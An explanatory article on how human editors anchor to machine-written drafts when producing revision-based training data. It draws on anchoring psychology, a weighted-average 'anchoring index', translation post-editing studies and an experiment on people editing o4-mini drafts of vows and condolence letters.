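# Anchoring of human editors to model drafts in revision-based training data

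## How edited drafts become training data, and what anchoring means

Language models learn part of their behaviour from example answers. Because answers that people write from scratch are slow and expensive to collect, some developers have a model draft each answer and pay a person to improve it. The edited answers are called revision-based training data. People who edit a draft tend to keep wording, framing and errors that they would not have produced alone. This tendency is called anchoring, after a similar effect in the psychology of judgement. A model trained on the edited answers therefore learns partly from its own writing, or from that of whichever other model supplied the drafts.

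### From a draft to a training example

In an invented example, a tenant writes that the landlord has kept the deposit to pay for repainting, and asks what to do. A model writes a 300-word draft that opens with a sentence of sympathy, gives a bulleted list of tips, and states that landlords have 30 days to return the money. An editor checks the deadline and finds that it depends on where the tenant lives. She corrects the statement, cuts two of the tips, and leaves everything else alone. This is post-editing, a term from translation, where people have long corrected machine output. The text she hands in is the edited response.

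The developer can now use the edited response in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to reproduce the edited response word by word when given the tenant's question. The deadline that the editor corrected and the sentence of sympathy that she left in place count equally as part of the right answer.

The other use is in a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. Here the developer labels the edited response as better than the draft and trains the model to favour answers like it. The sentence of sympathy now appears in both answers, so the pair carries almost no signal about it. One edited response can be used in both ways. How much training reinforces a sentence the editor left unchanged depends on the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

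### Anchoring

The sentence of sympathy may reflect the editor's judgement or only the draft. To tell which, we would need the answer she would have written from the tenant's question alone, and that answer doesn't exist. She might have written 160 words in plain paragraphs, started with the deadline, and never thought of offering sympathy. Anchoring is the pull of the draft on the final text, away from what the same editor would have written from scratch.

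The idea of anchoring comes from experiments on estimating numbers. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 for people who started from 10 and 45 for people who started from 65. Paying for accuracy did not reduce the effect. In another experiment, the starting point was the subjects' own work. High-school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 through 8, which is 40,320. The median estimate was 2,250 when the numbers were in descending order and 512 when they were in ascending order. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people multiply the first few numbers, adjust upward from there,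 and stop too soon.

The anchoring effect has held up well. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, reports a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, and the effect remains large after a correction for publication bias. It is weaker or absent when people merely happen to see a number beforehand, but that exception probably doesn't apply to editors, who work on the draft line by line.

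Anchoring is more complicated in a text than in a single number. An answer has a length, a tone, an order of points and a set of factual claims, and a draft might pull strongly on one of these and hardly at all on another. The wheel's number was also obviously worthless, whereas a model writes its draft for the question at hand and often gets it right, so moving towards it can be sensible. (Bokati, Krenovich and Le, in *How to Explain the Anchoring Formula in Behavioral Economics*, similarly note that an unexpectedly high asking price for a house may reflect good features that the buyer has overlooked.) Finally, the subjects in 1974 had to come up with a number of their own, while an editor who changes nothing submits the draft as the answer.

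Measuring anchoring requires knowing what an editor would have written without the draft, which is hard to observe. An editor who has read the draft cannot write as though she had not, and if she writes her own version first, it will influence her editing. Choplin and Tawney (2010), in *Mathematically Modeling Anchoring Effects*, solved this problem for numbers. They asked 160 passengers on Chicago's elevated trains how tall the Sears Tower was. Everyone first marked the height on a drawing, between the silhouettes of two other skyscrapers, without using figures. Half then had to say whether the tower was taller or shorter than 1,367 feet, and everyone gave an estimate in feet. Choplin and Tawney used the half who never saw the anchor to work out how marks on the drawing translate into feet, then calculated what each person in the other half would have said without the anchor. Nobody has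 an equivalent method for prose. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, came fairly close by having the same people edit drafts for some writing tasks and write alone for others, which keeps the person constant but changes the task.

### Other reasons a draft survives

Small edits are easy to count, but they aren't enough to establish anchoring, because a draft can survive for reasons that have little to do with it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), for instance, reports that authors who revised scientific abstracts changed AI-written ones by about 63 characters less than human-written ones. More of the AI text survived, but anchoring may not be the reason.

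A sentence may survive editing because it was good. If the tenant's draft advises asking the landlord for an itemised list of deductions, and the editor would have given the same advice in much the same words, she can keep the sentence without being anchored by it. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) had 30 novices write and edit audio descriptions, the spoken narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. The novices deleted and rewrote more when the drafts were worse, but subtle inaccuracies sometimes stayed in, and existing wording could anchor later edits. A surviving error is better evidence of anchoring than a surviving good sentence, because few people would have made the same error on their own.

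The instructions may have asked for small changes. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected edited responses for NVIDIA by having one group of people comment on each draft and a separate group edit it to fit the comments. Edits that followed the editor's own opinion instead counted as bad. Under a rule like that, if the comments on the tenant's draft mention only the deadline, an editor who dislikes the sentence of sympathy would still have to leave it in.

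The editor may instead have been saving effort. She notices that the bullets would read better as two paragraphs, reckons that the change would take ten minutes, and moves on. This is hard to distinguish from anchoring even in theory. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder et al., 2017) treats anchoring itself as sensible, because adjusting away from a starting point takes mental effort and past some point the extra accuracy is not worth it. On that view, the editor saving effort differs from the anchored one mainly in knowing what she is leaving undone. Tversky and Kahneman's payments for accuracy did not reduce anchoring, which is some evidence that more than laziness is at work, at least with numbers.

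Finally, researchers may have filtered the drafts before editors saw them. Wang and colleagues excluded responses that most of their commentators had rated perfectly helpful, since nobody could meaningfully improve them, and responses rated not helpful, which would have needed rewriting from scratch. This is reasonable, but it removes the drafts from which an editor would have kept nothing. If three drafts in ten are hopeless and never reach an editor, edits to the other seven will make editors look more attached to drafts than they are.

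Quality and selection can therefore produce a high survival rate even when the draft has no pull on the editor. Instructions and effort do make the final text differ from what she would have written, but they don't change her opinion of the draft, and she could still say what is wrong with it. The cause makes no difference in training, because the sentence is in the example either way. It matters to whoever collects the data, since looser instructions or better pay would fix the problems caused by instructions and effort but might do little about anchoring.

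### The anchoring weight and the anchoring index

A simple model makes the pull measurable. Choose some property of a text that one can express as a number, such as its length or how many errors it contains. Then

final value = λ × draft value + (1 − λ) × from-scratch value.

The anchoring weight λ (lambda) is the share of the final value that comes from the draft. At λ = 0 the editor chooses the value she would have chosen without the draft, and at λ = 1 she leaves the draft's value unchanged. Choplin and Tawney applied this formula, borrowed from older work on how people combine impressions, to estimates about the Sears Tower. The weight that best fitted their data was 0.47, meaning the passengers gave a number from a question nearly as much weight as their own prior idea of the building.

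Bokati and colleagues show that the weighted average follows from modest assumptions. Let p(s, a) be the price a buyer will pay, where s is the price they had in mind and a is the asking price. Assume that p always lies between s and a, that small changes in either lead to small changes in p, and that pricing two items separately and adding gives the same total as pricing them as a bundle. By the last assumption, p(s, a) = p(s, 0) + p(0, a). Each term depends on a single number, and a continuous function that adds up in this way can only multiply that number by a constant, so p = c₁s + c₂a. When the asking price equals the buyer's own price, p must equal it too, so c₁ + c₂ = 1, which gives the formula above with c₂ in place of λ. For texts, the adding-up assumption is natural for word counts and errors, which add up from one paragraph to the next, but shakier for tone.

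The from-scratch value is still the missing piece, but there is a way to do without it. Give two editors the same prompt and different drafts. If both would have written the same thing from scratch, and both have the same λ, the from-scratch term is identical in their two equations and disappears when one subtracts them:

final₁ − final₂ = λ × (draft₁ − draft₂).

The anchoring index is the difference between the final texts divided by the difference between the drafts, and it is an estimate of λ. For the wheel of fortune, it is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

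In the tenant example, suppose both editors would have written 160 words from scratch, and λ is 0.6. The first receives the 300-word draft and ends up with 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 160 = 244 words. The second receives a 100-word draft and ends up with 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 160 = 124. An observer who knows only the lengths of the drafts and final texts can calculate λ as (244 − 124) / (300 − 100) = 0.6, and then the length the editors would have written from scratch as (244 − 0.6 × 300) / 0.4 = 160 words. The observer couldn't determine λ from the first editor alone, because a cut from 300 words to 244 fits both a λ of 0.6 in someone who would have written 160 words and a λ of zero in someone who would have written 244.

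Real editors differ. If the second one is wordier and would have written 200 words from scratch, her final text has 140 words and the index drops to 0.52, although λ has not changed. The remedy is to assign drafts at random to two groups of editors and compare the groups' averages or medians. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), Jacowitz and Kahneman set out a standard procedure for numerical estimates. A calibration group makes estimates with no anchor, and the experimenters then place the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. The equivalent for editing would be two drafts that both lie within the range of what people would write without one.

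A second version of the index needs only one anchor, but unlike the first, it requires the from-scratch value. It is the anchored group's median minus the median of a group that saw no anchor, divided by the anchor minus that same median. It can show whether a long draft influences editors more than a short one, a difference that the two-draft version averages out. An unanchored median can be hard to get, though. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* had to use an official figure instead, because people in a preliminary survey struggled to guess how common such diseases were without a hint. For texts, the unanchored group has to write from scratch, and post-editing exists to avoid that expense.

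Random assignment accounts for the possibility that the edited text resembles the draft only because the draft was good, since both groups would on average have written the same thing without it. It does not account for instructions or effort, so an index of 0.6 from editors told to make small changes may reflect those instructions more than the editors' own tendencies. If someone has already discarded the worst drafts, the index applies only to the rest.

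It is also safer to treat λ as a property of the situation than of the person. Bokati and colleagues list values of 0.48 for ordinary house buyers, 0.41 for estate agents and 0.30 for charitable donations, and suggest that the weight falls as people grow surer of their own opinion. Expertise seems to reduce anchoring, but the agents were still anchored. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, by Röseler, Weber and colleagues, draws on more than 50,000 anchored estimates and reaches the conclusion in its title, so ranking individual editors by their λ would be a mistake. The constant share is also a simplification. Choplin and Tawney point out that if people start at an anchor outside the range they find acceptable and stop at the first acceptable value, they will all stop in about the same place, whatever they would have said without the anchor. An editor who works on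 a bad draft until it is just good enough may be doing something similar.

Texts can be compared numerically by wording, style or content. Wording is usually compared by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, relative to length. For style, Baumler and colleagues used a program that converts each text into a list of numbers, with texts by the same author getting similar lists, and measured how similar the lists for two texts were. For content, one can count claims, recommendations or errors and check which ones from the draft remain in the final text.

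Comparisons of wording and style yield distances between texts. Two people who write from scratch will almost never produce the same words, so their texts differ even if λ is zero. A large distance between two edited responses can therefore be mostly ordinary variation between writers, and an index built on distances needs a baseline from unaided writers to be read as λ.

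## Translators working with and without a machine draft

Translation researchers have studied the effect of drafts for longer than anyone else. Translation suits the question because the source text fixes what a translation has to convey, so researchers can give the same text to some translators with a machine draft and to others without one. The second group's work shows, at least on average, what the first group would have written without a draft, which is hard to find out for other kinds of writing.

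*DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022) compared translation with and without a machine draft, using 18 professional translators and six languages. One of the English sentences was "Inland waterways can be a good theme to base a holiday around." An Italian translator with no draft wrote, roughly, that the waterways of the interior can be an excellent starting point for organising a holiday. Another Italian received a draft from mBART-50, an open-source translation model, that called the waterways "a good theme to found a holiday". This translator changed the ending to "on which to base a holiday" and left the rest alone. The edited sentence is good, but it keeps the word "theme", which the translator without a draft had dropped. One sentence is weak evidence, because another Italian working without a draft might also have kept "theme", so researchers compare averages over many sentences.

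### Speed, quality and priming

Translation agencies use machine drafts to save time. Green, Heer and Manning (2013), in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, tested the practice on 48 professional translators, 16 each for Arabic, French and German. They used 27 English sentences from four Wikipedia articles, on subjects such as the 1896 Olympics and schizophrenia. Each translator worked from scratch on some sentences, chosen at random, and was given a draft for the rest. The drafts came from Google Translate in March 2012, and translators could edit, ignore or delete them. Crowd workers then compared the finished translations of each sentence, two at a time.

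In all three languages, post-editing was faster than translating from scratch, and the crowd workers ranked the edited translations higher, though the effect on quality was weaker in German. Green and colleagues call the gain in quality surprising, since raw machine output at the time was far below the work of a skilled translator. Evidently a mediocre draft can still help a good translator, but six of the 16 German translators were faster on average without drafts.

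The result on quality needs some caution, because the judges were not translators and saw one sentence at a time. Fischer and Läubli (2020) point out in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* that this kind of test has overrated machine translation before. In a well-known comparison, raw machine output seemed equal to human translation, but the human translations were rated higher when other researchers had raters read whole articles or had professionals do the rating. Readers may also care about qualities that a count of errors leaves out. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, describes an older experiment by Fiederer and O'Brien on a software manual. Participants ranked post-edited translations higher for accuracy and from-scratch translations higher for style, and 63% of their votes for a favourite went to from-scratch translations.

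Green and colleagues also tested for anchoring, which translation researchers usually call priming. They computed the edit distance between Google's draft of each sentence and every final translation of it, using the translations by people who had never seen the draft as a baseline. The edited translations were closer to the draft in all three languages, and the differences were far too large to be due to chance. The edited translations still differed from the draft, and Green and colleagues suggested that developers could train translation systems on them, creating a "virtuous cycle" in which people and machines both improve. The edit distances in the same paper measure how close this revision-based training data stays to the machine's wording.

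### Post-editese

Translations differ statistically from texts originally written in the same language. For instance, they tend to have a smaller vocabulary and to carry over habits of the source language. Linguists call this translationese. In *Translationese and Post-editese*, Daems, De Clercq and Macken (2017) coined "post-editese" for the traits that might distinguish post-edited translations from translations made from scratch, but they looked for such traits and found none. Toral (2019) found several in three existing datasets, each containing from-scratch, machine and post-edited translations of the same texts.

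Toral's first measure was lexical variety, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The dog saw the cat" has four different words out of five, so its lexical variety is 0.8. The table gives the lexical variety of the machine translations and the edited texts relative to the translations written from scratch. The older systems were either rule-based, working from dictionaries and grammars, or statistical, assembling a translation from phrases in earlier translations. Neural systems, which replaced both, generate the translation with a neural network.

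| Texts | Systems behind the drafts | Machine translations | Edited texts | Edited ÷ machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, German to English | 2 statistical, 2 rule-based | −2.9% | −2.1% | 0.70 |
| News, English to German | 2 statistical, 2 rule-based | −3.6% | −1.8% | 0.50 |
| News, Spanish to German | 2 statistical, 2 rule-based | −5.9% | −1.3% | 0.21 |
| Subtitles, English to German | 4 statistical, 4 neural | −10.9% | −3.9% | 0.35 |
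| Subtitles, English to French | 3 statistical, 2 neural | −6.0% | −1.2% | 0.19 |
| News, Chinese to English | Google Translate | −7.0% | −4.8% | – |

The edited texts had less variety than the from-scratch translations in all six rows and more than the machine translations. Toral's explanation is that a translation system tends to produce the wording most frequent in its training data. The editor puts some variety back, but the draft primes the editor, so the result is less varied than what a translator would have produced alone.

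The last column is the one-draft version of the anchoring index, which Toral doesn't calculate but which follows from Toral's percentages. It ranges from 0.19 to 0.70. The Chinese row has no value because the machine translations Toral measured there came from a better system than the one that supplied the drafts. The other rows have problems too. Volunteers translated the subtitles from scratch, whereas professionals did the editing. In the first three rows, the human translators worked from the original Czech news texts, while the machines translated German, English or Spanish versions. The editors in the first five rows were also told to edit lightly, which leaves more of any draft in place.

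Two of Toral's other measures deal with interference, the influence of the source language on the translation. For sentence structure, Toral replaced every word with its part of speech and trained a language model on these sequences for each language. The models show whether the order of nouns, verbs and so on in a translation is more typical of the source or the target language. The edited texts were 2% to 14% closer to the source language than the from-scratch translations were, and the machine translations were generally closer still. Dividing the edited texts' gap from the from-scratch translations by the machine translations' gap again gives 0.18 to 0.41 for the first five rows. The results for length were less consistent. In the news texts, the edited translations stayed closer to the length of the source than the from-scratch translations did. The German subtitles showed little of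 this effect, and the French ones showed the opposite. Toral suspects this is because volunteers translated the subtitles from scratch, and amateurs tend to translate more literally.

The fourth measure, lexical density, is the share of content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) in a text. Edited texts were less dense than from-scratch translations in every case, but their density didn't always fall between that of the drafts and that of the from-scratch translations. In the English-to-German news texts, the drafts were 0.7% less dense than the from-scratch translations, and the edited texts were 2.5% less dense. Anchoring to the draft alone would have put the edited texts between the two, so something else must have contributed to their low density.

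In the subtitles, the neural systems produced less varied text than the statistical ones, and people who edited neural drafts produced less varied text than people who edited statistical drafts. The difference between the edited texts is 0.27 of the difference between the drafts for German and 0.33 for French, fairly close to the values in the table. The same calculation for rule-based and statistical drafts of the news texts gives values from 0.38 to 1.67. An index above 1 makes no sense as a weight, so these values are probably mostly noise.

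Daems and colleagues found that neither readers nor a trained program could reliably tell post-edited translations from those made without a machine draft. They had 13 professionals and 10 master's students translate some newspaper articles from English into Dutch and post-edit machine drafts of others, which produced 87 texts of each kind. The paper does not name the system that wrote the drafts. In a survey, 174 people, mostly students, looked at pairs of translations and marked the ones they thought were post-edited. They were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Daems and colleagues then described every text by 55 features, such as word length and the number of connectives, and trained a program to tell the two kinds apart. The most promising version was right 68% of the time in trials on the training texts, but 44% of the time on 16 texts it had not seen.

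Sixteen texts are too few to support a conclusion, since 44% is seven correct answers and chance would give eight. The survey is better evidence, but it shows only that readers can't see the difference. A shift of a few percent in vocabulary can matter in a training set of a hundred thousand answers even if nobody would notice it in a 150-word article. The editors also edited heavily, making about 52 word-level changes per 100 words, so these texts may have kept less of their drafts than Toral's did.

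Castilho, Resende and Mitkov (2019), in *What Influences the Features of Post-Editese?*, got mixed results in one experiment. In April 2019 they used Google Translate to translate eight news texts and three chapters of *Alice in Wonderland* from English into Brazilian Portuguese. A professional and a student each edited the drafts lightly, and another professional and another student edited them fully. In the news texts, the machine drafts were more varied than the existing human translation, with a ratio of 0.49 against 0.47, which is the opposite of Toral's finding. All four edited versions also had a ratio of 0.49. The light edits changed fewer than two words in a hundred, so they could hardly have changed the ratio. But the professional who edited fully changed about 25 words in a hundred, and the variety of the text still matched the draft.

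The professional who edited fully did depart from the draft on another measure, the omission of pronouns, which Portuguese often allows where English does not. Castilho and colleagues scored how many of the original's pronouns were missing from each version. In the news texts, the draft scored 0.49, the human translation 0.61 and the professional's full edit 0.67, while the three other editors' versions scored between 0.48 and 0.50. With one person for each way of editing and no significance tests, this evidence is anecdotal. Still, it suggests that research on post-editese may have confused two questions, whether edited texts share a fixed set of traits, such as a poorer vocabulary, and whether they resemble their drafts. If they share fixed traits, the studies contradict each other. If they resemble their drafts, their vocabulary is poorer only when the draft's is, and Toral's results and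 those of Castilho and colleagues can both be right.

The newest findings still conflict. Schumacher (2025) compared students' English-to-French translations made from scratch with those made by editing neural machine translation output. The edited texts had less lexical variety and followed the source syntax more closely, but did not differ significantly in lexical density or sentence length. Volkart and Bouillon (2024) made a similar comparison in professional settings. In *BlAInded by Fluency*, Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026) cite that study among eight whose results conflict, sometimes within a single study.

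Machine drafts still seem to have the traits that Toral blamed for post-editese. In *Lexical and Syntactic Diversity*, Volkart and Bouillon measured raw machine output and found that the output of neural systems had not become more varied over time. Output from large language models was slightly more varied but still overused the same words, and its syntax followed the source about as closely as before.

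### What editors do with better drafts

If a draft's traits carry over into the edited text, a better draft may carry over more. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which professionals translated English documents, including news, a lease and an audit report, into Czech. The researchers prepared 15 versions of the same documents. Eleven had drafts from neural models the researchers had trained, mostly snapshots of one model at different stages of training. Two had drafts from Google and Microsoft, one had an existing human translation, and one had only the English text, to be translated from scratch. Fifteen professionals each received a mixture of versions, without knowing which drafts were human.

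The editors kept more of a draft when it was better. The edited text had a similarity to the draft of 0.65 for the weakest model, 0.80 for Google and two of the better models, and 0.90 for the human translation, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap in short sequences of letters. Better drafts did not reliably save time. Translating from scratch took about 6 seconds per word, and editing took between 4.1 and 8.3 seconds depending on the system. Editing was slower than translating from scratch for six of the 13 systems. Some of this variation comes from differences between editors, because only one editor worked on each version of each document.

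A second group of professionals then reviewed the results, with instructions to correct only true errors. The quality of the final texts had no significant relation to the quality of the drafts. Zouhar and colleagues had also mixed in unedited output from one of their better models. The reviewers found more serious errors in it than in the edited translations, with an average severity score of 0.83 against about 0.51 overall. Yet they changed it hardly more, with a similarity before and after review of 0.92, compared with an average of 0.93 for the edited texts. The instructions probably explain part of this, since correcting a true error may take only a few letters. But a reviewer told to make only such corrections will not necessarily make up for the lack of a proper edit.

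Sarti and colleagues found larger gains in speed, perhaps because their two systems were further apart in quality. Each of their 112 short English documents went to three translators per language. One translated it from scratch, one edited a draft from Google Translate, and one edited a draft from the weaker mBART-50. The median gain in speed ranged from 32% for Vietnamese to 119% for Dutch with Google's drafts, and from 10% for Arabic to 95% for Italian with mBART-50's. The translators didn't know there were two systems, but they changed less of Google's text in all six languages. They left about a quarter of Google's sentences unedited in Dutch and Italian, but only about 3% in Ukrainian and Vietnamese.

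Sarti and colleagues did not assess the quality of the final translations, so high acceptance could mean that the drafts were good or that the editors trusted them too readily. Fischer and Läubli show why it is hard to tell which from the number of edits alone. They took documents from a multinational insurance company, translated half of the segments with a neural system trained on the company's own texts, and used professional human translations for the other half. Ten of the company's translators then edited the documents, believing that a machine had translated everything. They were asked to correct grammar and spelling but leave the style alone.

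The translators into French changed 28% of the human segments and 38% of the machine segments. Into English, the figures were 13% and 25%. The translators into Italian changed more of the human segments (27%) than of the machine segments (20%). In all three languages, translators left most segments unchanged, whether a human or a machine had written them. Isolating a draft's influence on the translator requires two different drafts, assigned at random.

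### One editorial, two drafts from GPT-5

In September 2025, Scourneau and De Faria Pires had GPT-5.0 translate 18 British newspaper editorials into French, each with two different prompts. One prompt asked only for a translation. The other also asked for varied vocabulary and syntax, natural French expressions and no calques, which are phrases carried over word for word from another language. The second prompt produced translations with a richer vocabulary and sentence structures less close to the English. For example, in translating "A paradigm shift is needed", the plain draft kept "paradigm", while the idiomatic draft used a phrase meaning roughly "a real change of course is essential".

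Scourneau and De Faria Pires had class time for only one editorial, so they picked the most typical of the set, a 594-word piece on the future of the European Union. Twelve master's students of translation, all native French speakers, edited a draft translation of it in class. Six, chosen at random, got the plain draft, and the other six got the idiomatic one. The students had 110 minutes and could use the internet but not translation tools. They had a lot of training in translation but little in post-editing, and they didn't know where the drafts came from.

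This is the two-draft design that the anchoring index requires. Scourneau and De Faria Pires don't calculate the index, but dividing the difference between the edited texts by the difference between the drafts takes only their average scores:

| Measure | Plain draft | Idiomatic draft | Edited from plain | Edited from idiomatic | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical density | 0.549 | 0.564 | 0.548 | 0.561 | 0.87 |
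| Lexical variety, whole text | 0.506 | 0.534 | 0.503 | 0.530 | 0.96 |
| Lexical variety, 50-word windows | 0.847 | 0.864 | 0.852 | 0.867 | 0.88 |
| Syntactic distance from the source | 0.437 | 0.494 | 0.462 | 0.477 | 0.26 |

The first two measures are Toral's. The third averages lexical variety over every stretch of 50 words, because longer texts repeat more words and score lower on the simple ratio. The fourth compares the grammatical tree of each English sentence with that of its French translation, and a higher score means the translation follows the English structure less closely.

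The students' edited texts kept nearly all of the difference in vocabulary between the drafts. If λ is 0.9, a student's own habits account for a tenth of the result. The second decimal is unreliable because the scores in the table are rounded. The drafts differ in lexical density by only 0.015, so rounding could put λ for that measure anywhere from 0.75 to 1. But all three values of λ are high, and the differences between the two groups of edited texts were statistically significant on all three measures. The values are also well above most of those from Toral's data, possibly because GPT-5 leaves fewer clumsy words to replace than the systems of the 2010s did, or because students defer to drafts more than professionals do.

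The students changed more of the sentence structure. Those with the plain draft moved further from the English and those with the idiomatic draft moved slightly closer to it, so both groups seemed to be converging on about 0.47. Scourneau and De Faria Pires suggest that French and English grammar put a soft limit on how far a translation can depart from the source. That would explain why the plain group moved no further from the English, but not why the idiomatic group moved closer to it. The index of 0.26 is rough because the students varied so much on this measure that the gap between the groups is no larger than its standard error. The article's other three syntax measures are too noisy to use. They give indices of 0.78, −0.29 and −0.50, and a negative index would mean that students with the idiomatic draft ended up with the more literal translation.

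The experiment also examined how the students handled errors in the drafts. Two experienced translators agreed on a list of 31 errors in the plain draft and 24 in the idiomatic one, then checked what every student had done about each error. Students with the plain draft left 49.2% of its errors untouched and successfully corrected 30.6%. Students with the idiomatic draft left 70.8% untouched and successfully corrected 15.2%. Although the idiomatic draft had fewer errors, the average student overlooked more of them, about 17 compared with about 15 in the plain draft.

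One error was an omission in the idiomatic draft. The editorial described a war that had "horrified European populations", and the plain draft used the equivalent French phrase. The idiomatic draft had the war shocking "les opinions publiques", which is smooth French for public opinion but leaves out "European". Three of the six students did not restore the word. The French sentence sounds fine, so an editor has to check the English to notice the omission, and students don't always do so. Scourneau and De Faria Pires cite an earlier study by Volkart and colleagues, in which students who did not have to read the source first edited almost as if there were no source. Those students also missed around half of the errors in their drafts, which came from a neural system.

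The gap between 49.2% and 70.8% has several possible explanations. Editors may trust a draft more when its wording is fluent. Scourneau and De Faria Pires add that editors may get bored and lose attention when a draft needs little rewriting. They also concede that the six students with the idiomatic draft may have been less alert that day. The groups did overlap, as one student with the plain draft missed about three quarters of its errors or more, depending on the annotator, which is worse than most students in the other group.

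The two drafts also contained different errors. Asking for natural French presumably removes some awkward literal phrases, which are the easiest errors for a native speaker to spot. If the remaining errors are mostly shifts in meaning, editors will miss a larger share even if they are just as careful. An experimenter could test whether fluency itself makes errors harder to find by planting identical errors in a plain draft and a fluent one.

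Students who edited the idiomatic draft missed a higher share of its errors, but their texts had fewer problems overall. Counting overlooked errors, botched corrections and new mistakes, the annotators found about 22 problems per text from the idiomatic draft and 27 from the plain one, though they sometimes considered the errors in the idiomatic draft more serious. Students with the plain draft made more edits, some of which went wrong, and introduced about 5.5 new errors each, compared with 3.3 in the other group. A newspaper might reasonably prefer the texts from the idiomatic draft. For training data, the kind of error also matters, because an error in the draft can survive in several texts, as the omission of "European" did in three out of six, while a student's own slip is likely to appear in only one.

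These results come from one article, one language pair and 12 students, and Scourneau and De Faria Pires warn against generalising from them. The result on errors fits Zouhar and colleagues' concern that fluent neural translations may be harder to edit correctly. Professionals might do better than students, and better still with help, such as software that highlights the words most likely to be wrong. *QE4PE* (2025) tested such highlights and found that their usefulness depended on the subject matter, the language and the editor's speed. Highlights made by people differed only modestly in effect from automatic ones, so more accurate highlighting may not be enough to make editors catch the errors they now miss.

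## Writers trying to put a model's draft into their own voice

People who write wedding vows or an apology usually want to sound like themselves, so they have more reason than most editors to remove a model's style from a draft. Translators, for example, have to convey what someone else wrote and may not care much whose phrasing they use. Baumler and colleagues tested how well people remove a model's style from this kind of personal writing.

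### Vows, apologies and condolence letters

To choose the tasks, Baumler and colleagues asked 88 people which kinds of writing should most reflect the writer's personal style, and kept the eight most popular answers. They registered their main hypotheses in advance, so they could not adjust them to fit the data. They recruited 100 people for the main study and analysed 81, leaving out anyone who did not finish or who edited none of the drafts. Leaving these people out probably makes editing look a little more thorough than it is.

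Each participant picked six of the eight tasks and listed some invented details for each, such as where the couple met. For two of the tasks, participants wrote the text alone. For the other four, OpenAI's model o4-mini turned the details into a draft of about 150 words, and participants spent at least two minutes editing it to reflect their own style. Supplying the details themselves let participants concentrate on style, though they still reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts. Before editing, two drafts based on one person's details were no more alike than drafts based on different people's details, so the details did not give the drafts a personal style.

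One participant's notes for a condolence letter recalled a dog who was always happy and licked everyone. In the model's draft, the dog greeted people "with excited licks and the happiest wiggle". The participant split that sentence in two and kept the detail about the wiggle. By contrast, a participant who wrote alone about a brother called him "the best brother I could of asked to have in my life".

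### Measuring style

The program that Baumler and colleagues used to turn texts into lists of numbers is called a style embedding. Its developers train it on texts by known authors, so that two lists are close when the author is the same, even if the subject is not. The similarity of two texts is then the cosine of the angle between their lists, treated as arrows:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b).

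For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Lists that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. Real lists are much longer, and their individual numbers have no obvious meaning such as "uses many commas", so the score measures how alike two styles are but not what they have in common.

Baumler and colleagues tested six embeddings on the texts that participants had written alone. For each text, they used the embedding to look for the same person's other text among 81 candidates. The best embedding, LUAR, ranked the right text first 45% of the time and in the top eight 83% of the time, compared with 1% and 10% for guessing. LUAR clearly captures something specific to the writer, even in these short texts, but its top-ranked text is wrong more often than not.

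### What editing changed

The table gives the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The last column repeats each comparison with another embedding, CISR, as a check. All the differences are statistically significant.

| Comparison | g (LUAR) | g (CISR) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the writer's own unaided texts, after editing compared with before | 0.55 | 0.48 |
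| Similarity to the model's texts, after editing compared with before | −0.41 | −0.55 |
| Edited text's similarity to the writer's own unaided texts, compared with the model's texts | −1.43 | −2.30 |
| Similarity among different people's edited texts, compared with their unaided texts | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Similarity among different people's edited texts, compared with the raw drafts | −0.69 | −0.66 |

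Editing moved the texts towards the writer's own style and away from the model's, and the scores of a commercial AI detector moved in the same direction (g = −0.45). But the edited texts were still much closer to the model's style than to the writer's. On the tasks where participants considered personal style most important, average similarity to their own writing rose from about 0.51 to 0.56 and similarity to the model's fell from 0.73 to 0.69, which closed about two-fifths of the gap. Even closing the whole gap would not have been enough, since a text in someone's own style should presumably be closer to their other writing than to a model's.

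The edited texts were also less varied than the texts people wrote alone, though more varied than the raw drafts. If similarity scores are about equally spread out in all three groups, the effect sizes imply that editing restored a third of the missing variety as measured by LUAR and two-fifths as measured by CISR, which would put the anchoring index for variety a little over 0.6. Baumler and colleagues don't make this calculation, and it is only a rough guide.

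Participants didn't perceive this gap. They rated their edited texts as more like them than the drafts (g = 0.56), and as no less like them than the texts they had written alone (g = 0.01). Their ratings correlated only weakly with LUAR's scores (r = 0.24). When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 of the 81 chose editing a draft, 20 chose writing alone, and three chose using a draft unedited.

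### Individual changes, shared leftovers

Participants' edits made the drafts sound more like their own writing, not just more human. An edited text was more similar to its writer's own unaided texts than to other people's unaided texts (g = 0.56 with LUAR), but it was even more similar to texts that other people had edited (g = 1.14).

These two results are consistent because people changed different things but started from the same model's style. Suppose a draft has 20 features that mark it as the model's, and each editor changes five of them at random. Any two edited texts will still share about 11 of those features (20 × 0.75 × 0.75), while both editors will have changed only about one (20 × 0.25 × 0.25), and they may not have changed it in the same way.

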